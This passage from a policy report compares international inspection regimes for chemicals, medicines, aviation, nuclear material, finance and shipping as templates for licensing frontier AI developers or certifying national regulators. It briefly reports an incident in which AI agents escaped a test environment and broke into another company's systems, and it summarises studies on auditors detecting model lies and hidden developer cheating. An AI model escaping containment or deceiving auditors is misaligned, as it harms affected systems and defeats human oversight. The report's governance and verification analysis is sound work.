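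Companies report to a national authority, which passes their figures to the OPCW. According to the UK Government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain declares past production within 90 days of the end of the year. It declares planned work with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and with Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before.

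The OPCW then selects plants to inspect. It visits those with the most dangerous chemicals according to risk, and picks most of the others partly at random. For Schedule 3 and ordinary plants together, the convention caps a country's yearly inspections at 3 plus 5% of its declared plants, or at 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such plants can receive at most eight inspections a year, so a plant's average chance of a visit is at most 8%. The cap of 20 takes effect at 340 plants. In a country with 1,000, the average chance is at most 2%, so plants in the largest chemical industries are the least likely to be inspected.

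The OPCW gives the government, not the company, notice of an inspection, usually five days ahead for an ordinary plant. Officials from the national authority accompany the inspectors, who tour the site, read production records and check that the plant matches its declaration. An inspection of an ordinary plant lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

A chemical company can protect its trade secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. Staff might cover a control panel or remove papers unrelated to the inspection. If inspectors take a sample, they can set their instruments to identify only the chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the analysis doesn't reveal what else is in the sample. An AI inspector might similarly run an agreed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, without copying the model.

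National law requires companies to cooperate with inspections. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence under an Indian act of 2000. India had received 393 industry inspections by the end of November 2024. For a long time the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year worldwide, but it reduced the number during the pandemic. It planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025, 130 of them a year at ordinary plants. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so about 4% are inspected each year.

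The results of inspecting chemical companies are hard to judge. Inspectors mostly find mistakes in declarations, such as a wrong production figure or a plant that should not have been listed, and no routine inspection is known to have caught a company making chemical weapons. That may be because inspections deter companies, or because very few would have tried anyway. The OPCW has had clearer success with governments' own weapons. In 2023 its inspectors verified the destruction of the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that member states had declared.

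Not every member was as honest with the OPCW. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but left parts of it out. The OPCW has "no doubt" that the Syrian authorities of the time kept trying, without success, to mislead its staff about the size of the programme (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors noticed inconsistencies early on but could not resolve them while the government deceiving them controlled the sites, records and witnesses. That government fell in December 2024, and its successor began to help. OPCW staff visited sites with Syria's national authority in January 2026, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

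### Challenge inspections, which nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters expected some members to cheat at undeclared sites, so they let any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at a private company or a military base. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The state can still limit what inspectors see to protect secrets, which is called managed access, and it has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter.

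On paper, this is probably the strongest right of inspection in any worldwide arms treaty, but no member is known to have used it since the convention took effect. A government that challenged another might have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the suspect used the 108 hours to clean up, the suspect would seem innocent and the accuser would look foolish. The accuser might also face a challenge in return.

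Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have preferred methods less confrontational than demanding an inspection of another member. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison in samples collected on British soil instead of demanding an inspection in Russia.

Governments might make as little use of a similar right in an AI treaty. A better design would let the agency's staff order an inspection when evidence reached an agreed level, so that no single government had to make the accusation. The IAEA can already do this. North Korea refused such an inspection anyway, but its refusal put the case before the Security Council within weeks.

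### Medicine: inspecting the factory and rating the regulator

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the closest comparison for AI because it uses both designs. It examines individual medical products and the sites that make them, and it separately rates the national regulators that oversee manufacturers.

The product check is called prequalification. WHO started it for vaccines in 1987 and for medicines in 2001, when UN agencies wanted to buy cheap HIV drugs from manufacturers whose home regulators they did not always trust. The manufacturer applies by submitting a file on the product's quality, safety and effectiveness. WHO's assessors study the file, and its inspectors visit the factory and, for many generic medicines, the organisation that ran the clinical studies. WHO usually invites the national regulator to observe the factory inspection. WHO adds products that pass to its public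 lists and reinspects their factories from time to time. By the mid-2020s the lists contained several hundred medicines and well over a hundred vaccines.

To rate a regulator, WHO's assessors use a questionnaire of more than 250 items on topics such as licensing, inspections and the monitoring of side effects. They place the regulator on a scale from 1 to 4, where level 3 means a stable and well-functioning system. About 70% of countries fall below level 3. A regulator at level 3 or above can apply for a further evaluation of how it performs in practice, and those that pass become WHO-Listed Authorities. There were 39 of these in August 2025, most of them in Europe.

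| | Prequalification | Rating of regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The manufacturer | The government |
| What WHO examines | One product, its data and its factories | Laws, staff, procedures and performance |
| Result | A place on a list of products | A level from 1 to 4, and possibly a place on the list of authorities |
| Main use | Telling UN agencies and poorer countries what they can safely buy | Directing help to weak regulators, and showing whose approvals others can rely on |

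The two procedures depend on each other. WHO will not prequalify a vaccine unless the regulator overseeing its production works properly, because someone has to check each batch and watch for side effects long after WHO's inspectors have left. WHO can also shorten its own review of a product that a trusted regulator has already approved.

Some evidence suggests that WHO-prequalified products are better. In a WHO survey of malaria medicines in six African countries, published in 2011, more than a quarter of the samples failed quality tests, but fewer than 4% of the prequalified ones did. Part of this difference probably reflects who applies, because a careless manufacturer is unlikely to ask WHO to inspect its factory.

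In March 2022, WHO inspectors found manufacturing shortcomings at a vaccine factory in India, even though WHO had judged the country's vaccine regulator to be well-functioning. The factory made Covaxin, a Covid-19 vaccine from the Indian company Bharat Biotech, which the regulator had approved. WHO suspended supply through UN agencies, and the company agreed to reduce production while it fixed the problems. WHO had listed the vaccine under an emergency procedure rather than full prequalification, but the inspection served the same purpose. WHO could not stop sales in India, where the approval remained valid.

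Prequalification does not cover manufacturers that never apply. Later in 2022, WHO linked contaminated cough syrups from another Indian company to the deaths of dozens of children in the Gambia. The syrups were not prequalified, and WHO's rating of the Indian regulator covered only vaccines. A voluntary inspection scheme for AI would leave the same gap, because the developers that most need inspection would be less likely than others to request it.

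Manufacturers seek prequalification because it leads to large orders. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys vaccines for nearly half the world's young children and normally requires prequalification. No buyer has comparable influence over frontier AI developers, whose customers are mostly private businesses and individuals. But a group of governments could decide to buy only models that an international body had examined.

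### Foreign airlines in Europe

The European Union adds its own checks of individual airlines to the international audits of states. Since 2014 a foreign airline has needed a safety authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before it can fly passengers or cargo there commercially. The airline applies directly to EASA, which reviews its documents and safety record, including the results of inspections of its aircraft at European airports. EASA examines airlines that seem risky more closely, and sometimes audits them at their headquarters. It also considers the home regulator's results in ICAO's audit.

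Assessing airlines individually allows finer distinctions than the American system, in which every airline from a Category 2 country faces the same restrictions. But EASA relies on the home regulator's work. An airline can't apply without a valid operating certificate from its own country, and EASA doesn't have the staff to supervise hundreds of foreign airlines day to day.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended Pakistan International Airlines' authorisation to fly to the EU in July 2020, shortly after Pakistan's aviation minister said that nearly a third of the country's pilots might have dubious licences. EASA had concerns about the airline's own safety management, but it also doubted that Pakistan's regulator could oversee its airlines, so its check on one company became a review of the state's oversight as well. It lifted the suspension in November 2024, after both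 the airline and the regulator had improved.

The EU's separate list of banned airlines shows the same pattern. Even when examiners can judge companies individually, they often reject all of them because their regulator is weak. In June 2025 the list contained 169 airlines. The EU had banned 142 of them because their national regulators were inadequate, another 22 were Russian, and only five were listed for serious failings of their own.

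### Has direct inspection ever worked without the state?

The nearest case is Iraq after its defeat in 1991. The Security Council made the end of Iraq's weapons programmes a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq formally consented to inspections by the IAEA and a special UN commission, but under threat of force and severe economic sanctions. Its officials hid documents and equipment, and in September 1991 soldiers trapped inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back papers about the nuclear programme.

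Inspectors in Iraq destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions and dismantled the nuclear programme, despite the government's hostility. After the American invasion in 2003, investigators found that Iraq had not rebuilt its stockpiles. Inspection can therefore work against a hostile government and without an honest national authority. But it required Iraq's defeat in war and years of sanctions, which nobody could impose on the United States or China, and the inspectors still left in 1998 when cooperation broke down.

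Euratom is more encouraging, because it needs no force and relies much less on national authorities. Nuclear operators in the EU send their accounts of nuclear material directly to the European Commission, whose inspectors can visit them. If an operator resists, the Commission can seek an order from the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can also impose penalties itself. In 1990 it temporarily placed a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration after the company broke the accounting rules. The European Central Bank has similarly direct powers over large banks.

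Euratom's member states also consented, but they did so once, by treaty, and gave the Commission powers that no worldwide inspectorate has. They were also neighbours building a common market and common courts. A global AI agency could copy Euratom's rules much more easily than it could build the trust between governments that makes those rules work.

WHO and EASA can examine a company without a new treaty with its government, because the company applies to be examined to gain access to buyers or airports. But they still rely on a competent home regulator for most of the continuous supervision, and EASA and WHO's vaccine programme require one for approval.

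No international body has run a lasting inspection programme without the consent of either the state or the company, and most programmes also need a working national authority. This weakens one of the main arguments for certifying developers directly, that an international agency could make up for weak domestic regulators. Outside inspectors can catch a regulator's mistakes, as they did at the Covaxin factory. But for them to check American data centres as the IAEA checks nuclear plants, the United States would first need an office that knew where the data centres were, what chips they held and who was using them.

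## Sovereignty and secrecy: what each design asks a state to give up

A government that lets foreign inspectors into a frontier laboratory risks showing them how some of its most valuable technology works. This is the main argument for certifying states instead. As Trager and colleagues present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging whether a frontier model is safe requires deep access to the model and to the methods behind it.
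2. International inspectors with that access would learn technical secrets, and some of the secrets would reach rivals.
3. The home states of the leading developers will not accept this.
4. Domestic regulators should therefore examine the developers, and the international agency should deal only with the regulators.

Trager and colleagues call the domestic regulator a "firewall" between developers and the agency. The case for this firewall is strong only if the three claims above are true, and each is only partly true.

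### How much can an auditor judge from outside?

Most outside auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. Even this usually depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes access to models' inner workings as "highly limited". Auditors are also short of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the research group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

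Black-box tests can still reveal a lot. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, an auditor needs no further evidence that it can. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may know the answer and be trained to withhold it. Developers can reduce this problem by lending auditors a version that doesn't refuse. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but they suggest full access when a model's abilities increase sharply or when the decision to release it depends on the test.

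Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors to measure what deeper access adds. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access. The auditors mainly needed more queries and a larger network to detect whether a simple classifier favoured one group of people over another, and access to the classifier's internals barely helped.

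Access mattered far more when the developer cheated by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. An auditor with full access to the model's internals averaged about 0.7.

In the third test, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90, slightly less than auditors with 100 transcripts and one layer. Auditors with both 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But when auditors with full access were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, they averaged 0.67.

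These are laboratory results, and the first two tests used tiny models. They suggest that outside access is adequate for some questions but weak for the ones that rival states would care about most, such as whether a developer is hiding something. They also suggest that deep access would not settle those questions.

Developers can keep access narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An international inspector working under these terms would learn few secrets, but might also learn too little to reach a judgement.

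### Would inspectors leak what they learned?

Trager and colleagues worry about agency staff learning a developer's algorithms, data preparation methods or training settings. Some of these secrets are simple enough to remember. An inspector who understood a way to train models ten times as efficiently, for example, could pass it on without copying a file. Hackers could also steal whatever the agency stored.

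Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass on know-how. Domestic regulators have this problem too. An American official who examined OpenAI and then Anthropic could carry a technique from one to the other. That would upset OpenAI but matter less to the US government, since the technique would stay in the country.

The evidence from the IAEA is too thin to support the argument. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that states have used the agency to discover technological secrets. But two of the three works they cite are mainly about civilian nuclear assistance, in which governments openly share equipment and training, rather than inspections. In the most notorious theft of nuclear designs, which involved no inspector, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor.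 He later led Pakistan's enrichment programme.

IAEA inspectors have also worked close to sensitive technology. In 1983, six countries with centrifuge programmes agreed with the IAEA and Euratom on how inspectors could enter the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium. Inspectors could come at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year, and operators could shield details of the machines.

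The agency had to learn to protect a different kind of secret after the Gulf War of 1991, when it began to use intelligence from governments to look for hidden sites. Governments feared that the IAEA would expose their spies or reveal what their satellites could see. The agency responded by:

- making staff sign non-disclosure agreements;
- letting only a few of them see the material;
- punishing breaches of confidentiality;
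- strengthening its computer and physical security.

Governments could also brief the director general in private. In a closed session in February 1993, the board saw American satellite photographs of North Korean sites, shortly before the agency demanded a special inspection there. Allison Carnegie, one of Trager's co-authors, and Austin Carson have argued that these protections led governments to share more intelligence.

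Trager and colleagues expect similar measures to help an AI agency only in some cases. One reason for caution is that an inspected developer has much less choice about what to hand over than a government sharing intelligence. The agency's members can also leak information. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran, for example, often reach journalists the day member states receive them.

The UN inspections in Iraq offer the clearest warning. The Oxford Martin School notes that Saddam Hussein obstructed them partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting him. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Powerful states supply many of an inspectorate's experts and much of its equipment, so they are well placed to misuse it. China and the United States would each have reason to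 worry about the other's staff in an AI agency.

### What the United States accepted for chemical plants

The United States has accepted inspectors from its main rival before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a privately owned missile factory in Utah. American inspectors did the same at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Both teams mostly stayed at the gates, and each side knew the other had given up as much.

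The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to give up more, because inspectors go inside private plants. The Senate attached conditions when it approved the convention in 1997, and Congress passed a law to implement it in 1998. The conditions and the law set three limits that would probably reappear in any American law on AI inspections.

| Limit | For chemical inspections | Possible equivalent for AI |
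|---|---|---|
| Warrants | If a company refuses entry, officials must get a warrant from a judge | A developer could make the government go to court before inspectors enter |
| Presidential refusal | The president can deny an inspection that may threaten national security | The president could close a laboratory whose work had military value |
| Samples | No sample may leave the country for analysis | Inspectors would have to test models on American soil |

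The warrant requirement reflects the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, so negotiators could hardly agree to drop it. For a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to get. For a challenge inspection without the owner's consent, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause, which a foreign government's accusation might not be enough to establish.

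The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to reconcile with the treaty's rule that no state may turn away a challenge inspection. No president is known to have used it, but the occasion has never arisen. The rule on samples requires those from an American plant to go to laboratories in the United States. This weakens a different safeguard, because the OPCW can normally send samples to laboratories in several countries so that nobody has to trust one government's chemists.

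The American record therefore shows that a leading state can admit inspectors, but it suggests that such states will insist on being able to stop an inspection when the secrets are most valuable. Other members of an AI treaty would have to decide how much an inspection is worth on those terms, and would probably demand the same exceptions.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international control of AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes him as rejecting attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* gives the same phrase with "in" instead of "and".

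On Klare's wording, the United States would reject even an international body that only audited its regulator. The UN's wording leaves a little more room for the IAIO, which would let each government control its own developers. The rest of the speech was discouraging for both designs. The speaker dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation and warned that overregulation leads to centralisation.

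China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, urged governments at the same meeting to reach a consensus on global AI governance. Two months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither statement offered to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese developers. Both sound much friendlier to an international agency, but China gives up little by supporting cooperation.

The two governments have since begun to deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).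 The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

These are signs that the United States will discuss AI risks with its main rival, which it might not have done a year earlier. But none of the reported commitments involves an inspector, an auditor or an international agency. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Either kind of agency would require a considerable change in American policy.

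### Checking a model without seeing it

Managed access could ease some of the fear of leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as reading rooms for documents, escorts for visitors and computer accounts that expire. Evaluators could also study a model's internals through a controlled connection without being able to copy the model. But the people given access would still see sensitive material and remember some of it.

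Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight detailed proposals for an AI treaty and found that seven included on-site inspectors. Their review covers technical feasibility but not whether states would let the inspectors in.

Newer methods try to replace the human observer with a computer program. The most developed is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data sealed off even from the owner of the machine. A test could work like this:

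1. The developer and the examiner both read the test program and approve it.
2. The developer supplies its model and the examiner supplies its questions, both encrypted.
3. The chip runs the test in the sealed area and signs a record of the program it ran.
4. Both sides see the result, but neither sees the other's data.

The examiner's questions must also be kept secret. A test for biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) uses a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic as its leading example of such two-way secrecy. Harack believes companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today.

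A related system can answer less precisely defined questions about secret software. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a language model that runs inside secure hardware, examines a private codebase and issues a signed verdict without revealing the code. It could check, for example, whether a program implements the method described in a paper. The signature proves that the check took place, but the verdict can still be wrong if the model makes a mistake.

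These tools are not yet strong enough for a treaty between great powers. Harack considers confidential computing probably adequate for commercial models, but warns that it was not built to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Ansari notes that attackers can extract secrets from such hardware by measuring its power use or timing, and finds it better suited to small checks on one chip than to a training run across thousands of chips.

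*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A state could probably evade the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that wanted to cheat.

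The Oxford Martin School similarly judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its preferred scheme uses a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A developer would run its training at home and publish coded fingerprints of the data, which reveal nothing by themselves. It would later bring the data to the neutral site, where a program would check that the data matched the fingerprints and that the training had followed the rules. The data would then be deleted. The site would need better security than any publicly known design offers.

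Physical inspection is the most intrusive method and also the most ready for use. Ansari rates it as deployable today, while most of the methods that would protect secrets still need research. The secrecy argument is therefore fairly strong in 2026, but engineers may close the technical gap it relies on.

### A regulator that hides secrets can also hide its own laxity

The firewall between developers and the agency also blocks evidence about the regulator. An auditor who is not allowed to see how a model works has to rely on the regulator's account of why it approved the model. If the approval was careless, the regulator can withhold the files that show this by claiming they contain trade secrets, and the auditor may be unable to tell whether that is the real reason.

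The Oxford Martin School describes a conflict of interest between states. Those that want to check others tend to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, while those being checked tend to prefer an intermediary because it helps them protect their secrets. The United States and China would be in both positions at once, since each would want to see inside the other's laboratories while protecting the secrets of its own.

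A made-up example shows how much a barrier to auditors' access can weaken a certificate. Suppose China thinks an American regulator is equally likely to be strict or lax. Auditors with full access would certify 90% of strict regulators and 10% of lax ones, so a certificate should make China 90% confident that the regulator is strict. Now suppose the regulator can withhold files, and the auditors therefore certify half of lax regulators and still 90% of strict ones. The same certificate should raise China's confidence only to about 64%. That might be enough for China to buy a chatbot, but probably not to give up a military advantage.

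Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in 2025 that countries may not trust each other, so their agreements on AI need to be verifiable (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). States that already trust each other's regulators have the least need for certification, even though it works best among them.

Defenders of certification can reply that if the United States would refuse inspectors altogether, a certificate worth 64%, based on a partial view, is better than a guess. Auditors could also refuse the certificate if the regulator withheld too many files. But this would push the regulator to disclose more, which would weaken the firewall's protection.

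The firewall also makes it harder for the IAIO to update its computing thresholds, which may depend on secret training methods. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons. Other governments would then have to accept on trust a standard that might favour that state's companies.

### What certification costs a state

Certifying states keeps foreign inspectors out of laboratories, but it interferes much more in a country's politics than direct inspection does. Direct inspection requires a law that makes a few companies admit inspectors. Under the IAIO, a parliament would have to create a regulator, pass licensing laws, perhaps ban trade with uncertified countries, and adopt new standards as they appeared. It would have some freedom over the details, but it could not reject the minimum standards without risking the country's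 certification.

The audit would also expose the state's failings. An inspector's report might embarrass one company, but voters, investors and rivals would learn from a failed audit that the government cannot do its job. Publishing the results puts pressure on the government, which makes publication useful but also makes governments dislike it.

The history of the FATF, whose lists of countries that perform poorly can deter foreign banks, shows why small states distrust such systems. Its roughly 40 members write standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow. The FATF's first blacklist, in June 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Dominica, Nauru and Niue, but none of its own members. Caribbean governments complained that rich countries had written the rules without them and then punished them for falling short. The IMF shared some of this concern. When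 it agreed in 2002 to help assess countries against the standards, it wanted the process to be voluntary and uniform, and the FATF suspended new rounds of blacklisting.

Pakistan, which spent four years on the grey list, argued that India was using the FATF against it. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly told members of his party that their government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list, and Pakistan said this proved its claim. The FATF describes its decisions as technical, but that is hard to demonstrate when a country's rival takes part in them.

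The FATF has tried to answer the complaint about poor countries. In October 2024 it decided to focus on its own members, other rich countries and those with large financial sectors. It now normally leaves the least developed countries off the list unless they pose a significant risk. An AI agency could make the same allowance from the start.

Some smaller states have asked for international oversight of powerful outsiders. At the Security Council in 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, called for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". State certification, however, would begin by examining the smaller states' own laws.

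The secrecy argument has little force for countries that have no frontier laboratories to protect. Direct inspection of about ten foreign companies would require these countries to give up almost no sovereignty, while state certification might require them to rewrite their laws to keep buying those companies' products.

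## Companies that operate in several countries

A government can oversee only the parts of a company that its own law reaches, and a frontier developer may spread its work over several countries. For example, a developer might have its legal seat and 20 lawyers and accountants in state A, train its models in a rented data centre in B, employ 300 researchers in C, and earn nearly all its revenue from customers in D. A would be the home state, and B and D would be host states. C would be neither, because the company trains, runs and sells its models elsewhere, even though the people who understand those models live in C.

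### Who answers for the developer

Under state certification, A's regulator would license the company and B's would license the data centre. It is less clear who should license the model. A has authority over the company, but the model is trained in B, where only B's officials can enter the data centre. C might have nothing to license, even though a thief could steal the company's training methods from its office there. D would admit the model if every country in the model's supply chain had a certificate.

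Suppose a criminal in D uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. D's government asks A's regulator why it licensed the developer, and A's regulator says it relied on checks in B. B's regulator says it checked the chips and the building, but not the model. Both regulators may have met the IAIO's standards. An auditor who examines one country at a time could pass both without noticing that nobody had examined the company as a whole.

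Under direct licensing, the developer would make one application, and one team would examine the company in A, the training run in B and, if the treaty allowed it, the researchers' work in C. After the attack on the hospital, D's government would know whom to ask. But the agency would still depend on all four governments.

| State | Link to the developer | Its task under state certification | Its task under direct licensing |
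|---|---|---|---|
| A | Legal seat | License the firm, and perhaps the model | Make the agency's licence compulsory for companies registered there |
| B | Data centre | License the data centre and check who uses the chips | Admit inspectors, and stop an unlicensed run |
| C | Researchers | Possibly none | Let inspectors question staff |
| D | Customers | Bar the model if a country in the supply chain has no certificate | Bar models without the agency's licence |

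### If B fails its audit, or the developer leaves A

Suppose the IAIO withdraws B's certificate because B's regulator has stopped checking who rents chips there. D has to bar the developer's next model, even if A's regulator is excellent and the developer did nothing wrong. D also needs a rule for models the developer trained while B was still certified. Barring those would punish the developer for a later failure by B's regulator, but admitting them would lead to disputes about when training ended.

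The developer would look for a data centre in another certified country. It could easily move its finished model, since a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Finding room for the next training run would be harder, because few sites are large enough. Decertification is supposed to make companies lobby for a better regulator, but this developer is a foreign tenant in B with no staff there, so it may leave instead, and B's regulator may stay as weak as before.

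Under direct licensing, B's weak regulator would matter less, because the agency's own staff could check the chips as long as B gave them access. If B left the treaty, the agency could only refuse to license training there and rely on D to keep out the resulting model. The two designs would then work in nearly the same way.

Moving a developer's legal seat is much simpler than moving a training run. The developer could form a company in state E and transfer its models and contracts to it, while the researchers and chips stayed in place. If E had no certificate, D would bar the model. If E had a certificate but a lenient regulator, the developer would have lawfully chosen a new supervisor. An agency's licence could still apply to the company in E if E belonged to the treaty. Otherwise the agency would lose the legal power it had through A, although B could still refuse to host an unlicensed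 developer.

### Four rules for assigning responsibility

A treaty could avoid some of this confusion by making one state responsible for each developer. It might choose that state based on where the developer is incorporated, does its computing or makes its sales, or on the nationality of whoever controls it.

| Rule | Responsible state | Main advantage | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
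| Incorporation | A | Public registers show where a company has its seat | Register somewhere else |
| Location of computing | B | Large data centres are hard to move or hide | Train in a lax country, or split the run among several |
| Place of sale | D | D can act without anyone else's consent | Keep the model for internal use, or give up the market |
| Nationality of control | Wherever the owners come from | New subsidiaries make no difference | Spread the shares widely, or hide the real owner |

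The rules also take effect at different times. B can stop a training run before a dangerous model exists, whereas D usually learns of the model when it is finished. A and the owners' state could act at any stage, but they might have no officials near the chips.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, argue that responsibilities should reflect each party's actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. In the made-up case, this would make B responsible during training. After release, responsibility would fall on whoever can switch the model off, who may be an engineer in C. A, where the company is incorporated, has the weakest claim under this test, although governments find incorporation the easiest rule to apply.

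### Ships that choose their own regulator

In shipping, the country that registers a vessel is responsible for it. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with which it has no other connection, often to save on taxes and wages, and sometimes to avoid strict supervision. Such a registration is called a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, and private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

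The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. A 1986 treaty would have defined it, but too few states joined for the treaty to take effect. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that other states could not use the lack of a genuine link to challenge a ship's registration.

Popular flags are not always lax. Liberian and Marshallese ships have long had good records in European ports, partly because port inspections make a bad flag expensive. But an owner who wants a lax flag can find one, and the victims of an accident may then struggle to find anyone to hold responsible.

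When the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, it was sailing under a Maltese flag and carrying oil that belonged to the French company Total. Its Italian owner held it through companies in Malta and Liberia. The French courts eventually held the owner, the manager, the Italian firm that had certified the ship and Total criminally liable, but the last appeal did not end until 2012. France, in the position of state D, could punish those responsible after the oil had reached its beaches, but it had not been able to choose the ship's regulator.

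An AI developer could register in a country with lax rules even more easily than a shipowner can, because it has no ship that must enter a port. Its customers might never know where it was registered.

### BCCI: many supervisors, and none for the whole bank

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, one main banking subsidiary there and another in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran the group from London, and the group did business in about 70 countries. Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for a bank that did almost all its business elsewhere, and had no legal power over the holding company, which was not a bank. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the Luxembourg and Cayman banks, so managers could hide huge losses and fictitious loans by moving them between the two.

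In 1988 supervisors from several countries formed a group to share what they knew about BCCI, but none of them took responsibility for supervising the whole bank. Regulators closed it in July 1991, after an auditors' report described fraud on a vast scale.

International guidance had recommended supervising banking groups as a whole since 1983, so ignorance of the problem was not the cause. The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors agree on common standards, responded in 1992 with four firmer rules:

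1. A capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a single group, including its foreign business.
2. A bank should get permission from both its home authority and the host authority before it opens an office abroad.
3. The home authority should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host authority finds that a bank or its home authority does not meet these standards, it may restrict the bank or keep it out.

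A 1991 US law already generally required foreign banks to have such group-wide supervision at home before opening US branches. In 1995 the EU required its banks to keep their head office in the country where they were registered.

Under these rules, A would have to supervise the whole of the made-up developer, including the training in B and the research in C. Both A and B would have to approve the use of the data centre. D could refuse the model if A's regulator was inadequate. The EU's 1995 rule would go further and require the developer to register where its managers actually worked, which might mean moving its legal seat from A to C.

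The Basel rules determine which authority is responsible for supervising a bank, but they don't ensure that the authority is competent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits from hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers through branches that Iceland supervised. Iceland's three largest banks had grown to nearly ten times the size of its economy. When they collapsed, the British and Dutch governments compensated the savers and later recovered the money. If state A were small, it could similarly become the lawful supervisor of one of the world's most powerful models without employing anyone who understood it.

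### A mining company with two routes to a permit

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) is the closest example of a worldwide body licensing companies directly, although each private company also needs a sponsoring state. The sponsor must use its own laws to make sure the company keeps to its ISA contract. If the company causes damage, the sponsor is liable only if it failed to take the necessary measures. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea warned against "sponsoring States of convenience", an obvious reference to flags of convenience in shipping.

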